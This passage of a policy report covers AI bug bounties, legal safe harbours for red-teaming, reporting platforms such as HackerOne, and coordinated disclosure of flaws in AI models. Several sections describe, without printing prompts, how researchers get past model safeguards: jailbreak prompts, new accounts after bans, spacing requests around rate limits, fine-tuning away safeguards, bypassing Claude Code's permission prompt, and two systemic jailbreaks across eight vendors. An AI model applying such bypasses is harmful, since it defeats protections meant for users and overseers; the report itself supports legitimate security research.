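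A wide scope also brings more work. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google suspended its bounty for open-source software in October 2026 because of a flood of AI submissions. That programme was not specific to AI products, but a small company that offers to pay for every bad answer from its chatbot could face the same problem. The company would do better to start with a few serious effects and add others later than to promise more than its staff can check.

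Some bad scopes are easy to spot. A policy may exclude the AI product the company is promoting, or put AI reports "temporarily" out of scope with no date for reconsidering, as Nubank did. It may list "model safety issues" without a definition, so neither the company nor researchers know what the term covers. It may exclude "expected behaviour" when the company has never described what it expects. The most worrying policies exclude a type of attack regardless of its consequences. Read literally, Tripadvisor's rule that attacks on its AI systems are ineligible would exclude a report from someone who had used its AI to reach other customers' data.

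## Giving researchers legal permission to test

A scope defines which reports a company wants from finders, but it doesn't stop the company from suing over the testing behind a report. To protect finders from such lawsuits, a company publishes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Most of these promises follow American law, which governs many of the leading AI developers.

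### What a finder risks

The main American computer misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Many violations are also crimes. How the law applies to attacks on AI models is complicated, partly because someone who types a hostile prompt usually has a valid account.

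Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures, such as passwords and encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be a copyrighted work, so the rule may apply to someone who bypasses these measures only to study a program. A wilful violation for "private financial gain" can be a crime, which may worry researchers who hope to earn a bounty.

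Terms of service add a third risk. In early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, whatever the user's purpose. A company can sue a user who breaches its terms, but closing the user's account is much easier. A researcher who loses an account may also lose the means to do other work.

Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* describes the best-documented case. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. When he opened two more accounts to finish the project, Midjourney closed those too and kept the subscription fees.

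It is hard to say how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions with people who already do such research, and acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. The Copyright Office found many published jailbreak studies by researchers who reported no trouble. One team limited its tests of Baidu's chatbot Ernie because repeated attempts led to suspension, but tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without incident. The risks seem to affect what people study. Meta's Llama models are popular with researchers partly because anyone can download and attack them without risking an account suspension.

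### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy applies only to criminal charges, so a company can still sue.

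In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne argued that the word "security" leaves out much AI research. For example, a researcher who sends a hiring assistant 1,000 invented CVs to see whether it marks women down is not looking for a security flaw. HackerOne asked the Justice Department to protect tests for bias, toxic content, misinformation and similar harms, but not to protect extortion or large-scale data theft. In October 2025, HackerOne told the White House science office in *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government had not yet extended protection to this research.

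HackerOne sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in the change. Its reading of the policy is still sound, because the definition mentions only security flaws and vulnerabilities. Research the policy doesn't cover isn't automatically illegal. The person with the CVs may not have broken any law, but lacks the assurance that a security researcher has.

### The request for a copyright exemption

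Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers won one in 2015. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) supported the request and recommended extending it to other harmful output. HackerOne also asked the Office to clarify how the proposed exemption would overlap with the existing one for security research.

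The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research. Warner's letter, quoted in Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, called it "essential to ensuring public safety and equity". Groups representing app makers and copyright owners opposed the request. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared it would cover any television or disc player with AI built in.

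The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that the obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, so an exemption would not stop Midjourney from closing an account.

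She also concluded that section 1201 probably did not cover the methods researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** Someone who logs in with valid details has not bypassed the login system, even if the company has banned them before. Hacking the login system would be different.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given time. Waiting longer between requests is closer to obeying the limit than evading it. Switching internet addresses did not appear to defeat an access control either.
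- **Jailbreak prompts.** The system processes them like any other prompt, and a nearly endless variety of prompts can pass its filters, so the filters do not control access in the way the law requires.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training that can weaken a model's safeguards. Those safeguards are unlikely to count as an access control, since harmless training can weaken them by accident.

The Register wrote that such methods were unlikely to violate Section 1201 on the evidence before her, which she called thin in places. Cohen overstates this in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* by presenting it as a ruling that they "do not violate Section 1201". Cohen also includes prompt injection among the cleared methods, although the Register's analysis was about jailbreaks. The NTIA, another federal agency, which advises on these exemptions, thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's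 hidden instructions would break the rule, and a court could agree.

Even so, the refusal may have helped researchers more than a narrow exemption would have. The Register worried that an exemption would imply that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose, and that the decision does not affect the CFAA.

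In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions in the next round into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which will go through a full review. The renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

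### The 2024 proposal and what developers offer

Longpre and colleagues did not want to wait for legislation, so they proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. These would cover any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, as long as the research itself is legal.

Under the first promise, a legal safe harbour, the company would:

1. make no DMCA claim over bypassed protections
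2. treat the research as authorised under the CFAA
3. waive any terms of service that prohibit it
4. make known that the research was in good faith if someone else takes legal action

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. The company would try not to penalise good-faith researchers, give suspended users a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Independent reviewers would assess applications for research access. For example, a university or non-profit could vouch for its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

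In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, avoid other people's data and promptly report what they found. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. These terms would not protect anyone from prosecution. Generating some kinds of image is a crime in certain countries even as a test, and only governments can change those laws.

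*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025), reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. The finding comes from the 2024 review, with some updates. Most existing promises covered only conventional security research. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" and some academic safety research. Anthropic had started paying for universal jailbreaks.

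Developers have since added programmes for particular problems, such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and the private jailbreak challenges. General permission was still narrow at the start of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only the steps needed to prove it. These terms suit a search for a missing ownership check but not a study of bias, which may find no vulnerability. OpenAI selected the members of its outside testing network and commissioned their work. Researchers could apply to a separate OpenAI programme for work on safety and misuse.

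### HackerOne's AI safe harbour, clause by clause

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that customers can add to their programmes. The company that adopts the text makes the safe harbor promise, and HackerOne does not guarantee it. Customers can use the text alone or with the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2022) introduced for conventional security research. The table compares the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* with the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

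| Clause | Gold Standard | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What finders may look for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| Purpose | Solely good-faith research | Good-faith research ("solely" is gone) |
| Who must benefit | The class of products or services tested, or its users | The AI system tested, or its users |
| Main condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines | The company owns or controls the system, and the finder reports the research to it |
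| Terms of service | Company waives conflicting restrictions | Company lifts restrictions "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Company will not sue or report the finder, even for bypassing technical protections | The same |
| If someone else sues | Company will make known that the research was in good faith | The same, if the finder asks and the company has the information |

The words "unintended outcome" make the biggest difference because they cover the bias and safety tests that HackerOne said the Justice Department's policy left out. Dropping "solely" may also help researchers who have a second motive, such as publishing a paper.

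The new text is narrower in other places. It protects research that mainly promotes the safety of the AI system or "those who use" it. The user of a hiring system is the employer, so a company could argue that research on behalf of rejected applicants does not qualify. A researcher could reply that a fairer system is a safer one, but a company that wants such research could avoid the dispute by adding "or anyone it affects".

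Read literally, the reporting condition also leaves finders unprotected until they report, and it is unclear what happens when their tests find nothing. HackerOne itself warns in its guide for programme owners that tying protection to terms accepted at the time of a report creates doubt about earlier testing. An adopter could remove this doubt by stating that protection begins when testing begins.

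The text gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith: withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competitor. It does not state who decides whether a finder acted in good faith. HackerOne's guide advises that the company should not decide alone. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. The guide also rules out withdrawing protection retroactively. These are good rules, but they appear in the guide and not in the promise the company adopts, and there is no independent arbiter. They are still better for finders than the terms of GitHub, which reserves "the sole right" to decide whether someone who broke its bounty policy did so in good faith.

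The text also doesn't mention suspended accounts. If a company has lifted its ban on jailbreaks for a researcher, it has less reason to close that person's account, but an automated filter may do so anyway. The text gives the researcher no way to appeal and no right to get the account back. It therefore covers most of the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal but very little of the technical half.

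According to HackerOne's guide, adopting the text does not change a programme's scope. A company can promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still reject every report of one. The promise may not cover products outside the scope, because the clause on bypassing protections refers to "the AI system in scope".

HackerOne switches on the Gold Standard text by default for new programmes, but customers must choose the AI text. Once they do, only their HackerOne account manager can turn it off. HackerOne's launch announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the AI text. Finders can check whether a programme has adopted it by looking for a badge on the programme's page.

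### Testing a chatbot that runs on another company's model

Suppose a shop has a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The shop has adopted HackerOne's AI text and put the chatbot in scope, but the model's maker has not adopted the text. A tester opens two accounts at the shop and uses one to ask the chatbot for the other account's orders. The tester then types jailbreak prompts to see whether the chatbot will give dangerous instructions.

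The shop's promise clearly covers the first test, which concerns the shop's own records and controls. It is less clear whether the promise covers the second, because the shop controls the chatbot's instructions and its connection to customer orders, but not the model or the safeguards that the model's maker built in. Under HackerOne's text, an adopter cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems.

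| Who might act | What they might do | What the shop's promise changes |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Sue, report the tester or close the accounts | The shop gives up suing and reporting, but may still close the accounts |
| The model's maker | Sue the tester or suspend the shop's access to the model | Nothing, though the shop can confirm that the tester acted in good faith |
| A prosecutor | Bring charges | The shop's permission helps for its own systems, and the 2022 policy helps only with security research |
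| A customer whose data the tester sees by accident | Complain or sue | Nothing, apart from the same confirmation |

The jailbreak prompts reach the maker through the shop's account. If the maker treats them as misuse and suspends that account, the chatbot will go offline for every customer. The shop should get the maker's written permission before inviting such tests, and list the permitted tests in its policy. Without that permission, the tester could try the jailbreak on the maker's own product under the maker's rules.

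HackerOne told the Copyright Office about cases in which a model's owner invites bias testing but the businesses that use the model do not. The Office found no evidence on this issue and left it unresolved. A tester who has permission only from the model's owner should not test those businesses' chatbots.

When a report involves another company, GitHub passes on the contents only after telling the finder and getting that company's written commitment not to take legal action. It shares the finder's name only with the finder's written permission. The shop could adopt the same rules, though these rules would not cover what the maker discovers from its own logs.

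### Why companies keep permission narrow

Companies mainly worry that people will use research as a cover for misuse. Someone caught collecting weapon instructions could claim to have been testing the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on whether the person obeyed the law and the company's disclosure rules. A court or reviewer could examine the person's conduct afterwards, so a wrongdoer would be no safer than before.

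This works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event. It works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while that person is still typing, and it cannot take back a dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues recognise that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the difficult part of a technical safe harbour, so they propose checking researchers in advance or reviewing suspensions afterwards. Klyman and colleagues likewise describe account protection for "vetted researchers".

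Cost is another concern. The Register noted that the expense of large-scale testing on an AI company's computers could affect the company's ability to offer free or cheap services. But a company can keep its limits on volume while lifting its ban on hostile prompts. It can also exclude people who copy a system to compete with it from the permission, as HackerOne does.

Critics suspect that companies restrict researchers to protect themselves. Longpre and colleagues warn that such restrictions can spare a company bad headlines and lawsuits while leaving the public worse off. Midjourney banned Southen after he had reported his results, which fits that suspicion, but one case is weak evidence about the whole industry.

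Granting permission can also benefit companies. HackerOne notes in its guide that some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so a clear safe harbour may help a company show that a researcher's test was not a data breach it had to report.

The risk of misuse justifies restricting account access much more than it justifies withholding legal protection. A company could promise not to sue over any good-faith test of its own systems, and require vetting only where a model's answers could be dangerous. A researcher would then need approval to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not to check a hiring assistant for bias.

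## Choosing between an own inbox and a platform such as HackerOne

A vendor that has decided which flaws to accept and what testing to permit also needs a way to receive reports. It can publish an email address or web form that its own staff read, or pay a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle the reports. A platform saves the vendor work, but it also means that another company reads the reports, and that company earns its money from the vendor.

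### What a platform does with a report

Suppose a tester finds that the shop's customer-service chatbot reveals other people's orders. If the shop uses a platform, the tester could have read the shop's scope, rewards and legal promise on one page before testing.

Testers also have accounts on the platform, which helps a company tell their traffic from an attacker's. Anthropic, for example, requires testers to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to include their HackerOne username in every request. HackerOne also gives testers a score, called Signal, that reflects the quality of their past reports.

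The platform can check the report before the shop's staff do. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) describes AI agents that look for noise, duplicates and out-of-scope reports. Other agents try to build a working demonstration of the flaw. By default, these agents cannot pay a bounty or change a programme's scope without human approval.

The AWS marketplace lists two charges for HackerOne's service. A fixed subscription covers access to finders, AI-assisted checking and tools for managing reports. The customer also commits to a pool of reward money and pays more if valid reports use it up. HackerOne passes the reward to the finder and handles the tax forms. This helps small companies because the finders come from about 150 countries, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025).

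If the tester and the company disagree, the platform's staff can mediate, but the company usually has the final say. Anthropic, for instance, decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. The platform can also publish the finished report on its site, under rules that the company largely sets.

A platform cannot make the shop fix anything. HackerOne (2026) reports that its customers now take 62 days on average to resolve a valid report, down from 135. But over two years, the number of valid reports still open grew by 131%. The average can only include resolved reports, so flaws that companies never fix do not raise it.

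A platform cannot make a company warn its users. OpenAI (2025), for example, assigns CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in its own products and publishes the records itself. A finder who wants an identifier has to ask OpenAI, even if they reported the vulnerability through Bugcrowd.

HackerOne has more power over finders than a company with its own inbox does. According to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), someone who misuses AI to produce bad reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. Finders use one account for every programme on the platform, so a ban hurts them far more than a single company's refusal would.

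### Who decides, who pays and who sees the report

Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne. OpenAI launched its bounty with Bugcrowd, and Google runs its programme itself. Two specialist services instead pay for flaws in other people's products. Huntr, which the security company Protect AI took over in 2023, covers open-source AI software. Mozilla's 0DIN, launched in 2024, buys jailbreaks and similar attacks on many companies' language models.

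| Arrangement | Who decides whether to pay | Who provides the money | Who sees the report before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, HackerOne and HackerOne's AI suppliers |
| Bugcrowd (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and Bugcrowd |
| Self-run (Google) | A Google panel | Google | Google |
| Huntr | Huntr, with help from the software's maintainers | Huntr's owner | Huntr and the maintainers |
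| 0DIN | 0DIN | Mozilla | 0DIN and the model's maker, at least |

Vendors on HackerOne and Bugcrowd keep control of the decisions that matter most to finders. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, it applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a bounty. It also topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, Pogorelec reports. Another vendor could have left those finders with the old amounts.

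A self-run programme keeps reports away from outsiders, which can matter for a serious unfixed flaw. In 2022, HackerOne disclosed that an employee had taken finders' reports and submitted them to customers to seek rewards. But a vendor that runs its own programme needs staff to check reports, and its finders have no mediator unless they turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Some companies combine the two, as Meta did when it dealt with Hodkasia directly but paid him through Bugcrowd.

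Huntr and 0DIN pay for some reports that vendors don't. Huntr covers open-source software, and the volunteers who maintain much of it have no money for bounties. The public programmes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay nothing for ordinary jailbreaks, so 0DIN may be a finder's only buyer. But Mozilla, which runs 0DIN, cannot authorise finders to attack another company's model. 0DIN also sells information about the attacks it collects, so a finder should ask who else will receive a report before the model's maker has dealt with it.

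### Anthropic's path from unpaid reports to a public bounty

In August 2024 Anthropic opened an unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne for security flaws in its websites, apps and other systems, according to policy versions that remain on the platform (Anthropic, 2026). The programme excluded attacks on the models themselves and directed reports of jailbreaks to an email address.

Anthropic's programme for reporting holes in its servers was unpaid, but it separately paid selected people to attack its models. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an invite-only bounty that offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for new universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted to start with a small group so that it could refine its process and answer participants quickly.

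On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed the unpaid programme to new reports and sent finders to a public bounty on HackerOne. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Its main rules on payment are strict but mostly clear:

- The first report that Anthropic can fully reproduce gets the reward, and later reports of the same flaw get nothing.
- Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty.
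- Products in beta or research preview count as "non-core" for their first month.
- A report that leads only to a security warning in the documentation may earn $100, as may a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination.
- Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners, and every finder must supply a working demonstration.

The rule about underlying causes could be hard on people who test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and finders have reported ways to bypass this step. Anthropic is working on a broad fix and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. A finder could therefore spend a week on an original bypass and earn nothing. Still, it is better that finders know this in advance, and paying separately for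 every bypass would be wasteful if one fix stops them all.

Anthropic considers some reports of publicly known flaws "case-by-case" when an official patch is less than seven days old, but elsewhere it excludes widely publicised flaws when the patch is less than 30 days old. If the patch is five days old, a finder cannot tell which rule applies.

Anthropic has also changed its rules on publication.

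| Version | When a finder may publish |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2024 | With Anthropic's express consent, even if the flaw is resolved |
| 3 September 2024 | After prior written approval |
| By October 2025 | After prior written notice from Anthropic |
| 7 May 2026 | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

The later versions add that Anthropic fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. This is a real improvement because "approval" implied that the company could refuse. But Anthropic promises only to acknowledge a report within three business days and sets no date for allowing publication. It gives other vendors much less freedom by setting them deadlines of 30 or 45 days from January 2027. It also tells its own finders to follow HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines, but doesn't explain what happens if these guidelines conflict with the instruction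 to wait.

Anthropic's public bounty still excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and hallucinations, and the company still takes reports of safety problems with its models by email. So even a large HackerOne customer uses an ordinary inbox for some reports. The policy versions don't include results, such as the number of reports or the time to a fix, so they cannot show whether paying brought in better reports.

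### What HackerOne's own figures can show

HackerOne publishes an annual report based on platform data and surveys. The figures below are the company's own, and each year runs from July to June.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties paid, all kinds | $81 million | $89.1 million |
| Valid reports, all kinds | 84,900 | 92,194 |
| Growth in valid AI reports | 210% in one year | 222% in two years |
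| Growth in programmes covering AI | 270% in one year, to 1,121 | Doubled in two years |

HackerOne's two growth figures for valid AI reports, 210% in one year and 222% over two years, are hard to reconcile. If it received 100 such reports in 2023–24, it would have received 310 the next year and 322 the year after, so growth in the latest year would have been only about 4%. HackerOne may instead have changed what it counts as an AI report or revised the earlier data. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because HackerOne publishes the percentages without the number of AI reports.

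The programme counts are even less consistent. HackerOne (2025) announced that 1,121 programmes "included AI in scope", but the full report counts programmes that had AI in scope *or* had received a valid AI report, so a company that never mentioned AI could be among them. An increase of 270% to 1,121 implies about 303 programmes the year before. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, reports in Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number doubled over two years. Starting from 303, that would give only about 606. Different definitions are a more likely explanation than nearly half the programmes dropping AI.

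Sprague also told Zorz that payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026. The increase for the full year to June was 10%. Both figures can be correct if most of the growth came in the second six months of that year, but the larger one is more useful for sales.

Even perfect counts of valid reports would not show whether AI products are getting safer. The counts rise when products have more flaws, when more people look for them, or when companies accept more kinds of report. In 2024–25, 35% of the growth in valid AI reports came from safety problems such as unreliable output, a category many vendors do not accept. HackerOne also claims that its programmes avoided $3 billion in losses that year, but this is an estimate, not an observed saving. HackerOne's own formula combines average breach costs with estimates of how likely each flaw was to cause a breach.

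The payment data are more useful because they show how unusual the large programmes are. In 2024–25, the 100 highest-paying programmes paid $51.4 million of the $81 million total. The remaining 1,850 or so, including those that offer no rewards, paid an average of about $16,000 each. HackerOne's published average of $42,000 per programme is therefore a poor guide for a small company's budget.

### Complaints about platforms

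The most basic complaint about platforms is that vendors are their customers. A platform that sides with a finder in a dispute risks losing a subscription, while one that sides with the vendor risks annoying someone who has few other places to go. Finders as a group have leverage, especially the best ones, because HackerOne would have nothing to sell if good finders left, but an unknown person with one disputed report has very little. HackerOne also pools and anonymises its customers' data in its annual reports to protect their confidentiality, so readers can see that a backlog exists but not which companies are responsible for it.

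The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* describes a broader worry that the company has moved away from its researchers and towards selling automated security to large businesses. The article acknowledges that the change may be a rational response to AI-generated reports. It gives little evidence that disputes now turn out worse for finders.

Critics of private programmes have a different complaint, that secrecy rules can keep users from ever hearing of a serious flaw. Defenders say a team new to this work can learn from 20 testers without having to answer thousands. Established programmes also use private ones to control the volume of reports. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Platforms make private programmes easy to run, but vendors choose the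 secrecy, and a company with its own inbox can keep flaws just as secret. A private programme could promise to publish resolved flaws after a fixed time.

Finders complain most about slow and disputed decisions. The best independent evidence is *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, which Akgul and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They asked 159 bug hunters to rate the factors that matter to them and interviewed 24. The biggest challenge was communication problems, such as unresponsive programmes and disputes. The study predates the recent surge in AI-written reports, which has probably made delays worse for many people.

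HackerOne has responded to that flood by making some finders wait longer. Sprague (2026) explains in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that the platform's triage now favours people with a record of valid, reproducible and original reports. She argues that good findings should not wait behind a hundred automated guesses, but accepts that the system is fair only if newcomers can move up quickly and see how HackerOne scores them.

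This is reasonable for ordinary web bugs but could work badly for AI products. Someone who has studied language models for years may have no history on HackerOne, so their first report, even of a dangerous prompt injection, would start at the back of the queue. Some customers go further. The team behind Node.js, a widely used open-source tool for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports in a month and could not cope. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that new finders must now contact the team on Slack, a chat service, instead of submitting through HackerOne.

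### AI that reads the reports

Many finders also worry about how HackerOne's AI uses their work. According to SC Media, after HackerOne launched a testing service that combines AI agents with human experts, researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their reports. If it had, finders would have helped build their own competitor without payment or consent. Sprague replied that HackerOne does not train generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, and does not let other companies do so.

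Singh and Prins repeat the promise in more detail. HackerOne uses two outside AI suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, which are not allowed to keep the data or train on it. The company logs its agents' decisions and invites finders to attack the agents through its own bounty.

These are good commitments, but they leave some uncertainty. Singh and Prins limit the promise to "confidential" data, while HackerOne's product documentation covers all customer and researcher data. A finder whose report is already public could conclude that only the documentation's promise applies to it. According to the documentation, data does not leave HackerOne's "controlled environment" when the AI processes it, but Singh and Prins write that the processing happens inside the suppliers' infrastructure. HackerOne may count that infrastructure as part of its environment, but it should explain this to people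 who report unfixed vulnerabilities to it.

A promise not to train on reports also doesn't stop the AI from using them in other ways. The agents read new submissions, compare them with earlier ones and look for patterns across a customer's programme. Most finders would probably welcome a faster answer, and checking for duplicates requires reading old reports. The fear about training is harder to settle because outsiders cannot inspect the process, and Singh and Prins do not mention an independent audit.

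Anthropic is both a customer and a supplier of HackerOne. *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, published by Anthropic, describes how Claude powers Hai, HackerOne's AI system. A report about another AI company's product could therefore pass through Anthropic's model before that company has fixed the flaw. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has misused such access, and the ban on keeping data is meant to prevent it. A competitor of Anthropic may still want to ask whether HackerOne can process its reports without Claude.

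### What a small company needs

A platform is most useful to a company that pays rewards or receives more reports than its staff can check. Paying finders abroad involves tax forms, identity checks and sanctions rules, and a small company has little reason to learn how to handle these for a few payments. A platform also helps a company that wants vetted testers for a sensitive feature before launch, because the platform already has many finders' track records.

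A platform reduces the total work less than its customers might hope. The security company Sophos has run a public bounty on Bugcrowd since December 2017, and reports that it received 7,091 submissions and paid $599,695 for 1,343 of them. That comes to about $450 per paid report and $75,000 a year, but someone also has to read the roughly four unpaid submissions for every paid one. The search-software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026 and still had to build its own AI checker, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026). The checker costs $2 per report and agrees with human staff 85% of the time, so at that rate it would have disagreed with them on about 200 of the 1,390 reports.

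Sophos and Elastic are much bigger and better known to finders than the shop. If the shop gets two reports a month and pays no rewards, a platform subscription would buy very little. A monitored address and a clear policy are enough, provided that:

1. at least two people read the inbox, so that a holiday does not delay an urgent report
2. the policy covers the chatbot and gives permission to test it
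3. the shop acknowledges reports within a few days and names a date by which the finder may publish
4. someone has the authority to switch off a dangerous feature while engineers repair it
5. the shop knows how to reach the maker of the model it uses

The last two matter more for AI products than for an ordinary website, because the shop may be unable to fix the model itself. No platform can supply that authority. A company without it should not open a bounty yet, because it would be paying people to find problems it cannot act on.

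If reports pile up, the shop can move to a platform in stages, starting with an unpaid programme or a small private bounty. It should keep its own inbox open after the move. A customer who notices someone else's order in the chatbot will probably not create a HackerOne account to report it, and a researcher with no Signal score may not be able to submit a report there.

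## Writing the report and finding everyone who needs it

A report sent to one company's inbox or platform account reaches only that company, but a flaw in an AI model often affects several. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, calls such flaws "transferable" in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), because models with similar training data or designs tend to share them. Whoever finds one then has to write a report that several companies can use, and work out which ones need it.

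### Two jailbreaks and eight companies

In early 2025 CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that each worked on many chatbots with almost no change in wording. David Kuzsmar's jailbreak worked on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. Jacob Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta's. CERT/CC contacted vendors itself and published a notice on 25 April. The dates below come from CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

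| Vendor | Date CERT/CC told it | Days until publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

CERT/CC's help was valuable because either finder would have struggled to reach seven vendors alone. But X got about a third as much time as OpenAI. The table has no row for Microsoft because the notice has no vendor entry for the company, though it lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected.

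DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and that it would keep improving its safeguards. The notice also says that various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. Other vendors may have answered privately, but users can't tell from the notice which chatbots are fixed.

### What a usable report contains

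A vendor's staff need enough detail to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and pass it to the right team. The table combines the standard report from *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) with requests developers made during the FLARE-AI study. That study, by Longpre and colleagues, compared existing reporting systems and designed a shared one.

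| What to include | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A newer version may behave differently, and staff could wrongly conclude that the report is false |
| Access route, such as a website, an API or another company's product | The fault may lie in the product around the model, which another company may have to fix |
| Settings, such as an extended reasoning mode | The same model can answer differently in another mode |
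| Time and session number | Staff can find the conversation in their logs |
| Country | Some of the vendor's legal duties depend on it |
| Exact steps, inputs and outputs | Staff can repeat the test and later check the fix |
| Number of attempts and successes | Staff learn how often to expect the failure and how many times to try |
| Expected behaviour, and any policy the output breaks | Staff can see why the finder considers it a flaw |
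| Impact, and who could suffer it | This determines how urgent the report is and who should handle it |
| Whether the flaw is public, and who else knows | A public flaw needs faster action, and vendors that share one can coordinate their fixes |

If a tester told the shop only that its chatbot "leaks customer data", the staff would have to write back for details before they could do anything. They could start work at once if the tester wrote that the chatbot on the shop's website revealed a second test account's orders in 7 of 20 attempts on Tuesday afternoon, attached the conversations, and added that nobody else knew.

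Impact can be harder to describe. Longpre and colleagues consulted researchers who pointed out that subtle misinformation may do little harm to one user but a lot to society, so a report should rate individual and societal harm separately. The researchers also doubted that outsiders can know whether training data or hidden instructions caused a failure. A finder who is guessing at the cause should say so.

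### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026. They found five problems:

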